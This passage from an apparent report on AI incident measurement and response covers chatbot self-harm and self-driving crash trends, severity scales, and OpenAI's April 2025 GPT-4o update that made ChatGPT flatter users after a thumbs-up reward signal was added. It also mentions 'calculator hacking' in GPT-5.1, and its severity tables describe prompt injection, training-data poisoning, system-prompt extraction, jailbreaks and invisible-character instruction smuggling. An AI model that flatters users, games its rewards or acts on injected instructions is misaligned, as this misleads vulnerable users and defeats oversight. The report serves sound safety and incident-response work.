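The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. For harm, the number of genuine cases in an incident database is a minimum for the true number. A language model searches the database for matching incidents. Its decisions agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though only three or four people rated each topic.

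Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure, and the direction of the two trends determines the class.

| Harm per exposure | Exposure | Class | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Falling | Rising | Mitigating | Close monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Rising | Falling | Concentrating | Protection for the people still exposed |
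| Falling | Falling | Receding | Keep the present measures |

If the data cannot show either direction, the result is Unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues chose this result, for example, for wrongful arrests due to mistaken facial recognition, because campaigners have documented only a few cases a year and nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police run.

Comparing two periods cancels out some errors. If a database misses 95% of cases in both years, its count will still grow in line with the real number. But if press interest rises between the two years, the database will miss a smaller share of cases, and its count will grow faster than the real number.

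The Unclassifiable label can cover both steady harm rates and rates that nobody can measure, which is a flaw because a regulator should respond to them very differently. When the method allows for uncertainty, it treats a change of less than about 5% as flat and labels flat trends Unclassifiable, even if excellent records show that the rate is steady.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The self-harm study shows that a count of database entries can be misleading. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

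The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase comes from two broad entries, one about harmful chatbot personas and the other about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

With no authoritative count to use, Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate:

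1. From web traffic and company figures, they estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. This is the rate of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The result is about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
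3. Using OpenAI's test results, they assumed that chatbots answered badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. Harm per exposure fell from 60% to 33%, so the class is Mitigating.

To allow for uncertainty, the method treats each estimate as the middle of a range. The 95% range runs from half the estimate to double it for harm, and from two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it for exposure. The method draws values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw. The final weights were 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

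The 58.6% is lower than the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these ranges, harm per exposure falls noticeably in about 82% of draws and rises noticeably in about 14%. The method subtracts the smaller share from the larger, and only the difference, about 68%, counts towards a definite class. This precaution is reasonable because the analysts chose the uncertainty factors by judgement.

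The assumptions behind the estimates are a bigger problem. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably far too high. The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years, but some evidence suggests that the fall was smaller. The estimates assume that the error rate fell from 60% to 8%, an 87% reduction, whereas clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers. If a 52% reduction had applied from August 2025, and user numbers had grown steadily that year, harm per exposure would have fallen by about 30% between the two years, not 44%.

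The exposure trend also comes entirely from user growth, because the estimate applies the same 0.15% rate to every month and every chatbot. It would not show whether distressed people became more likely to turn to chatbots during those two years, or whether the rate was higher on companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

### When harm doubles and use quadruples

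Total harm can rise substantially even when a failure mode is classed as Mitigating. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations in one year, of which 1,000 are harmful, and four million the next year, of which 2,000 are harmful. The class is Mitigating because exposure has risen and harm per exposure has halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the number of harmful conversations has doubled.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the class does not indicate the scale of harm, and they say that people should always read it alongside the estimates. The class is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a typical conversation has become safer, but much less useful to a crisis service that has to find staff for twice as many people.

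Mengesha and colleagues interpret a Mitigating result as a sign that safeguards are working, but the rate can halve without any improvement in safety. In the example, the original users might again have a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. The other three million could come from new, less vulnerable users and include another 1,000 harmful conversations. The overall rate falls because the mix of users has changed, and the people most at risk are no safer.

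The word "Mitigating" is likely to mislead on its own. A statement such as "half the harm per conversation, twice the harm in total" avoids the problem. Separate rates for new and existing users, or for adults and teenagers, would help show whether a safeguard caused a fall in harm per conversation. A full assessment would also have to subtract the harm that chatbots prevented, for instance by persuading someone to call a helpline, but nobody has a good estimate of that.

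### Self-driving cars, where companies must report crashes

Self-driving cars are easier to assess because US companies have to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues took 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 from the federal road safety regulator's records. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The classifier gave Mitigating a weight of 91%, much higher than in the self-harm study, mainly because the crash counts are more reliable.

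The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone gives a crash rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, so the rate falls in both cases.

Researchers can also use good crash records to check what news coverage alone would have shown. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 565 media reports, to California's records. Those records include every collision that companies testing self-driving cars must report within ten days. The media reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, but the paper's model of these delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so some very late reports raise the average. Recent months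 will look quieter than they were until those late reports arrive.

The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it to at most 0.199.

Abraham and colleagues also used a set of rules to sort each month into one of six phases, modelled on the course of an epidemic:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
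- rapid expansion and unmitigated
- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Gaps in the news record partly explain this poor result. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had at least one collision every month, so those months could never match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months. The sources also differ in coverage, since the news series includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a human supervising. (It is unclear why the paper counts 85 months, since the dates it gives span 74.) Even allowing for these problems, the news record was a poor guide to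 collisions in California.

Abraham and colleagues argue that a panel of experts could learn more from the same news reports. They read the reports themselves as a panel might, without convening one. They set aside the reports about Teslas, focused on California and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, a crash in June 2022 that marked the expansion of its rival Cruise, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. The last two fall within about six months of shifts that a statistical test found in California's collision record but missed in the news data.

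This is encouraging but weak evidence for expert panels. Abraham and colleagues had California's data when they wrote the paper, so they were not making a blind prediction. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so their reading could show where and when companies expanded but not whether driving had become riskier. A better test would give only the news reports to experts who had never seen the collision data.

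Deliberate misuse is harder for both methods because attackers do not report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify deepfake investment scams for this reason. Abraham and colleagues did classify deepfake incidents, using the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough measure of exposure. Under their six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 was "endemic and mitigated", but they reported it as "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. The change was sensible, but it shows that a label can depend heavily on the analyst's judgment.

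### OpenAI's published rates

Most private conversations about suicide will never appear in news databases, so a realistic count has to come from the companies that run the chatbots. OpenAI published its first such figures after lawsuits and public criticism. In August 2025, a California family sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

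On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days, including parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and on 27 October, it published estimates of how common three kinds of conversation were.

| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in undesired answers, live traffic | Acceptable answers on hard tests, before and after |
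|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50%, 97% |

The improvements are relative to the August version of GPT-5. The message rate for suicide is broader than the user rate because it includes implicit signs. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the figures would overstate the total. It is also unclear how many different people are involved over a year, since the same users could appear every week.

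To produce the rates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real traffic for matches. It warns that small changes in method can greatly change such low rates, and that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. But it did not publish its detection system's error rates or its sample size, so outsiders cannot apply the usual correction for false positives.

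These rates measure something closer to exposure than to harm. A person who mentions suicidal plans to ChatGPT may have had them long before, and ChatGPT may respond well. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly in real conversations. OpenAI published the percentage by which bad responses fell but not the level before or after, so outsiders can't calculate how many remain.

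The test results can't reliably fill this gap. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure seems to come from the 91% score on deliberately difficult suicide conversations. The score covers more than helplines and doesn't represent ordinary use. The tests can also exaggerate progress. For psychosis and mania, the share of failing answers in tests fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the reduction in live traffic was 65%.

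### How far the clinicians agreed

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 answers. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they approved of an answer, and OpenAI did not publish the approval rates. If each clinician approved half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

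The agreement figures also concern whether ChatGPT's answer was desirable, not whether the user was in crisis, so they don't directly support the rates of 0.07% and 0.15%. To check those rates, clinicians would need to label a random sample of conversations without seeing how the software had classified them.

### What has appeared since

OpenAI's later updates report new safeguards but no new rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also noted that a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits into one proceeding.

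In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests of difficult simulated cases, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The notes may help with dangers that appear only over several conversations, but because the cases were simulated, the tests cannot show whether such dangers have become more or less common.

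OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, measured use rather than distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for over three hours without a break. An average of under 15 minutes a day is reassuring about most teenagers, but it could hide a small group in serious trouble.

On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no parental alert had arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after parents link an account, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Their test gives good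 reason to check the alerts, but it covers too few accounts to estimate how often alerts fail.

Hospitals can see outcomes that OpenAI cannot. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the cases linked to chatbots involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This finding could help doctors decide whom to ask about chatbot use. But like the collection of 185 accounts, the study covers only people who came to attention, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk for an average user.

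Researchers still use the 2025 estimates because there are no newer ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the figures for emotional attachment, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026) cites the 0.15% for suicidal planning. Multiplying that percentage by 900 million users gives 1.35 million people a week, but the increase from 1.2 million reflects only ChatGPT's growth.

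OpenAI warns that changes in its measuring tools could make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, so even a new rate might not reveal a trend. OpenAI could largely solve this by running the old and new tools on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results. If the old tool found 0.15% in that sample and the new one found 0.20%, the difference would be due to the tool.

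## Severity ratings, escalation and the decision to act

Once an organisation has measured a failure, somebody has to decide what to do about it. Suppose staff at the online pharmacy have found that the chatbot wrongly approves taking ibuprofen with naproxen in 6% of replays. An orderly response has five steps:

1. Intake. The finding goes into one register, together with customer complaints, press enquiries and alarms from the monitoring software.
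2. An owner. One named person is responsible for the report until somebody closes it or takes it over.
3. A severity level. The owner ranks the failure on a fixed scale, and the rank sets a deadline.
4. An incident commander. For serious failures, one person takes charge of the whole response.
5. A decision. Someone with the necessary authority switches off the feature, withdraws the release, or writes down why it should keep running.

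Incident staff call the first sorting of reports triage. Escalation means passing a problem to people with more authority to act on it.

Microsoft advises that the incident commander need not be the most technically expert person. At the pharmacy, a pharmacist would judge the danger, an engineer would explain what switching off the chatbot would break, and the commander would weigh both. The commander's expertise matters less than whether everyone knows who is in command and what that person may decide. Microsoft recommends settling this before an incident, along with how staff will learn of one and whom they must tell.

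Night is when a team is most likely to have nobody on duty with the power to stop a release. At 3,000 wrong answers a week, the chatbot gives about 18 an hour, so it will give about 140 more if the commander has to wait eight hours for an executive to wake up.

### What developers have published about their procedures

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, outlines a similar sequence. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Under an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and OpenAI may write a retrospective "if needed". The framework does not include the severity levels or identify which role can order a rollback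 (replacing a released version with an earlier one).

Some companies gave more detail in answers to a questionnaire, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI listed escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander, a 24/7 duty roster and the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. It said it had tested a full rollback and run a live emergency drill in the past year.

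These are the companies' own answers, and a drill is easier than a real emergency in which people disagree about whether there is a problem. In November 2025, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal procedures that they hadn't published.

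### Why security ratings fit AI behaviour badly

Most ready-made severity scales come from computer security, where specialists sort harm into three kinds. A breach of confidentiality lets someone read data they shouldn't see, a breach of integrity lets them alter data or systems, and a loss of availability stops a service from working. The painkiller answer fits none of these, because nobody stole or altered anything and the chatbot replied promptly.

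Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced one of the few public severity scales made for AI. Its levels are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The table below shows how Microsoft would rate some typical cases. Its staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

| Case | Level |
|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an assistant send out another user's data, without that user clicking anything. | Critical |
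| The same attack works only if the user clicks a link. | Important |
| Someone poisons the training data of a model whose answers other people see. | Critical |
| Someone poisons a model whose answers only they see. | Low |
| Someone works out that a confidential record was in the training data. | Moderate |
| Someone gets a model to reveal its system prompt. | Not in scope |
| Hidden text makes an assistant give a user false medical advice. | None ("content-related issue") |

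The last case exploits the same weakness as the first. This table rates the flaw Critical if the attacker's text leaks a file, but gives it no level if the text tells someone to double their dose. Microsoft assesses content separately, under its responsible AI principles, so the omission is deliberate. A security team can reasonably use the table for the reports it receives, but a company with no other scale will have no way to rank bad advice.

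Adding a row for bad advice would not be enough, because the table assumes an attacker. When a customer's ordinary question triggers the failure, ease of exploitation matters much less than how often the chatbot fails and how many people ask it.

Severity also depends on who the user is. A chatbot that agrees with everything may mildly annoy someone planning a holiday, but it may endanger someone planning to stop taking their medication. Microsoft's more recent advice on AI incidents gives more weight to who is affected, and how, than to traditional security metrics. Microsoft also warns that staff without suitable categories will file AI harms under "other". If 40 complaints about excessive agreement are scattered among 2,000 miscellaneous reports, staff are unlikely to notice that they are related.

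The published parts of OpenAI's framework do not fill this gap. Its three risk tiers rate what a model could do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, rather than the harm it has done to users. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. By the rough estimate given earlier, the pharmacy's chatbot would cause about 16 serious bleeds a year. That is far below the threshold, but it is still a good reason to switch the chatbot off. OpenAI's internal plan covers a wider range of incidents, but outsiders cannot see how OpenAI ranks them.

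### Ranking failures by their harm

*CORTEX* (2025) proposes a scoring system for AI failures based on more than 1,200 cases in the AI Incident Database. It sorts the failures into 29 groups of technical weakness and scores each group partly by its likelihood. Because the database relies on news reports, the scores will probably be least reliable for failures that attract little attention, such as recommending a slightly high dose for children.

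In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for a narrower problem, jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Its staff score each jailbreak on four factors:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort a working attack requires
- how easily attackers can find the technique

The total score determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by roughly the same amount, because adding points is then the same as multiplying risks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at level 0, whatever its other scores are.

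A jailbreak's severity level can change even when the model's behaviour does not. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, would have been dangerous in December 2021. Every scanner can find that flaw today, so the same jailbreak would now be rated level 0.

Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. Staff may raise it, for example if no fix is available soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. The same rule would be useful for bad behaviour, because the people who discuss a product's rating often want to keep the product running. However, if the formula overrates a harmless fault, staff have to treat it as serious until somebody corrects the formula, and they will lose respect for the scale if this happens often.

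The pharmacy could use a simple scale like this one, in which all the levels and deadlines are invented.

| Level | Possible harm | Example | Decision due | Who can stop the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or serious injury | Approves ibuprofen with naproxen | Within an hour, day or night | Incident commander |
| 2 | Minor injury, or lost money for many people | Quotes the wrong price for repeat prescriptions | Same day | Head of the online shop |
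| 3 | Inconvenience | Gives last year's Christmas opening hours | Within a week | Product manager |
| 4 | None known | Sounds slightly too agreeable | Before the next update | Product manager |

Two further rules would make the scale safer. First, until staff have tested a failure, they should give it the level of its worst plausible explanation. Otherwise, a report that a chatbot "sounds slightly too agreeable" would stay at level 4. OpenAI's testers noticed something similarly vague before one of the company's best-known failures. Second, staff should rate reports with a common cause as one incident, since 50 separate level 3 complaints may add up to something more serious.

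### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a GPT-4o update turned ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, especially for users' mental health.

The cause lay partly in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together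 they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the totals are:

honest answer: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

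The honest answer wins while w is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, training rewards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

In OpenAI's usual checks before release, automated evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their results with those of users on the old version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as hallucination and deception, but mainly to track overall progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

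The remaining check was hands-on use by experienced staff. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to weigh these doubts against the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

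The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

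The main mistake was the decision to launch, and the response that followed was fast. The first repair came about three days after the rollout began, while the six faults in Anthropic's postmortems lasted between 4 and 34 days. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since users easily recognise excessive flattery and an earlier version of GPT-4o was ready to use.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, and someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour each time. It committed to blocking a release on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early.

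### What to do with a vague warning

The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops worried about this general problem, which they called Goodhart's law. It holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

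A hypothetical example shows how informative the testers' doubts could have been. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 of these and about 135 of the other 900. The chance that an update has a serious fault when testers feel uneasy about it is then 60 in 195, or 31%.

Suppose the A/B test is favourable for 80% of the good updates. If users dislike the fault, the test might be favourable for only 20% of the bad ones. Of the updates with uneasy testers and a favourable test, 108 would then be good and 12 bad, so the risk of a bad update falls from 31% to 10%. But users may like a sycophantic model as much as a good one, in which case 48 would be bad and the risk would still be 31%. The favourable test should therefore have reassured OpenAI about faults that users dislike, but not about sycophancy.

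A better process would have turned the testers' impression into something staff could measure. An owner could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and their best guess at what was wrong. If someone suggested that the model agreed too readily, the team could have written prompts in which agreement would be a mistake. For example, a user might plan to stop taking medication or send a furious message to a friend. Reviewers could then have compared answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which.

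This doesn't require a large test. If the old version wrongly agreed 10% of the time and the new one 20%, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 200 answers from each, which a team could probably collect and grade within a few days. Someone outside the launch team should hold the release until the test is done. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout for the decision, so it is unclear whether anyone had the power to do that.

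This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about 60% of both good and bad updates, their doubts would not help predict which updates were bad, and the estimated risk would stay at its original 10%. A company can check whether its testers' doubts are predictive by recording each tester's opinion before every release and comparing it with the outcome.

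The new rule also depends on somebody noticing a problem. A later model, GPT-5.1, still reached the public with calculator hacking.

### What stops people from escalating

Even a clear warning can fail to reach the leaders who need it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case that arose in internal testing, not in a released product. One team saw a warning in May 2026, but its full significance did not reach the leaders who handled a serious incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

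Competitive pressure can lead a company to override a warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the statement that OpenAI added no further security measures comes from the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly.

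Participants in the NIST workshops described the same pressure more generally. One complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude even where mistakes have serious consequences, and another pointed out that companies have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. Setting a deadline in advance helps because a manager who wants to ignore a level 1 failure has to break a written rule.

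It is often unclear who should handle an AI failure because these failures cross departments. One workshop participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity, and Microsoft handles content problems and security flaws through different processes. Specialised teams are sensible, but the person reporting a problem shouldn't have to choose between them. A single intake address, with one person who assigns each report, avoids this. The pharmacy also needs a contact at the company that supplies its model, because it can switch off its own chatbot but can't retrain the model.

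Even good advice to escalate readily can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation costs little and a late one can cost a great deal. Suppose an unnecessary escalation takes an hour from each of five people, worth £500 in total, and a missed failure costs £100,000. Escalating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 0.5%. But 199 of every 200 escalations at that threshold would be false alarms, and the five people would soon stop taking them seriously.

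Triage resolves most of this conflict. Having one person spend ten minutes on each of the 200 reports costs about £3,300 at £100 an hour. If that person escalates ten of them, including the real one, the total is about £8,300, compared with £100,000 for calling all five people about every report. Staff can then report anything that worries them without waking the incident commander. Automated alarms need tighter limits because software can easily produce thousands of flags a day, most of them wrong.

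One workshop participant expected users to ignore pop-up feedback surveys unless they were unhappy. The staff who read reports can become exhausted. Microsoft notes that they may see graphic or violent material for days on end, which harms them and can impair their judgement. It recommends scheduled breaks and orderly handovers.

Fear of blame is harder to measure, but it may keep people from reporting a fault that they caused or that a senior colleague approved. Microsoft advises managers to expect early warnings and never to penalise the people who give them. In 2025, xAI twice attributed Grok's behaviour to an unnamed employee. That may have been accurate, but public explanations like these give other employees a reason to hide their own mistakes.

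AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. In over 90% of the corporate cases, the whistleblower had reported internally, so internal reporting does not guarantee protection from retaliation. It may still be no riskier than going to a regulator, because the high percentage could reflect that most people tell their employer first. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people reported by each route and suffered no retaliation.

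### Channels for raising and appealing concerns

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for review by its safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the reviewers put each case on one of three tracks, "ready for disclosure", "minor investigation" or "larger investigation", with publication deadlines for the simpler ones. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

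This appeal concerns whether OpenAI should publish an incident. A tester who wants to stop a release can instead use OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society, including weak safeguards and gaps in the launch process. OpenAI prefers staff to start with ordinary discussion because such questions often require a lot of context. Staff can also go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

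Compliance reviews the concern with specialists and can pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy forbids retaliation and allows dismissal of anyone who retaliates.

The review only checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy states that it is not a formal investigation. If a tester had used this channel in April 2025, Compliance might have found that the right managers knew about the A/B test and the testers' doubts, and closed the matter, even though the launch was a mistake. To catch such mistakes, the reviewers would also have to ask what evidence would change the managers' minds and whether anyone had looked for it.

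The policy is also more specific about misconduct reports than about safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it promises anonymous reporters a message when the review ends but sets no deadline. The GPT-4o rollout took two days, so a review without a deadline could easily finish after the release under review. A company could fix this by automatically pausing a launch until Compliance has answered, at least for concerns that would be rated at the top severity levels. Some people would misuse such a rule to delay rivals' projects, but limiting the pause to, say, three working days would keep those delays short.

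Employees may also report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the policy protects them if they do so in good faith. It lists the California attorney general's hotline as one option. Going to the press is riskier. For staff in the EU, the policy notes that the law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time or when the public is in imminent danger.

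## Containing a failure, fixing its cause and checking the fix

Once someone with enough authority has decided to act, the first job is to prevent further harm. Engineers used to ordinary software may want to find the fault first, but Microsoft advises containment before investigation, with the investigation running alongside. Its 2026 guidance divides the work into three stages:

1. Stop the bleed. Within the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause the failure, apply filters or restrict access.
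2. Fan out and strengthen. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related failures and extend the protections to cover them.
3. Fix at the source. They change the classifier, the model or the process around it. This takes longer, and the first two stages buy the time for it.

In the first hour, the online pharmacy could send every question that mentions two painkillers to a human pharmacist. Its chatbot was giving about 18 wrong answers an hour, so a filter that catches 80% of the dangerous questions would reduce that to about four. Over the next day, staff would look for other pairs of medicines that the chatbot gets wrong in the same way. The filter doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong answer, so staff would also need to find and warn them. Reading a week's 50,000 questions at a minute each would take over 800 hours, which is why Microsoft considers automation essential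 at this stage. Finally, the pharmacy would correct its page on naproxen or remove the instruction to sound reassuring, depending on which had caused the failure.

### What each action can and cannot do

The times below are rough, and they assume that the company prepared the tool before it needed it.

| Action | Speed | What it leaves unfixed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Minutes to an hour | Other wordings and languages | Safe questions on the same subject |
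| System prompt change | Minutes to hours | The model's underlying tendency | Unrelated behaviour |
| Feature switch | Minutes | The same fault in other features | Whatever people used the feature for |
| Access limit | Minutes | The failure rate per conversation | Legitimate heavy use |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | Faults that the old version shares | Improvements made since then |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Copies of the old model still in use | Unrelated abilities |
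| Withdrawal | Minutes, or weeks with notice | Copies outside the company's control | Products and routines that depend on the model |

Companies often combine a fast action with a slower one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling back the update. The fast action can have side effects, as Anthropic found when a prompt instruction to keep replies short made Claude Code worse at coding.

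Microsoft's warning that block lists fail over time applies mainly to attackers who can reword a request. A filter can be a lasting fix if the bad input is easy to define, which a dangerous question about painkillers is not. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, describes a flaw that let invisible characters carry instructions the model could read but the user could not see. Engineers added code that strips a fixed range of 128 characters from every request.

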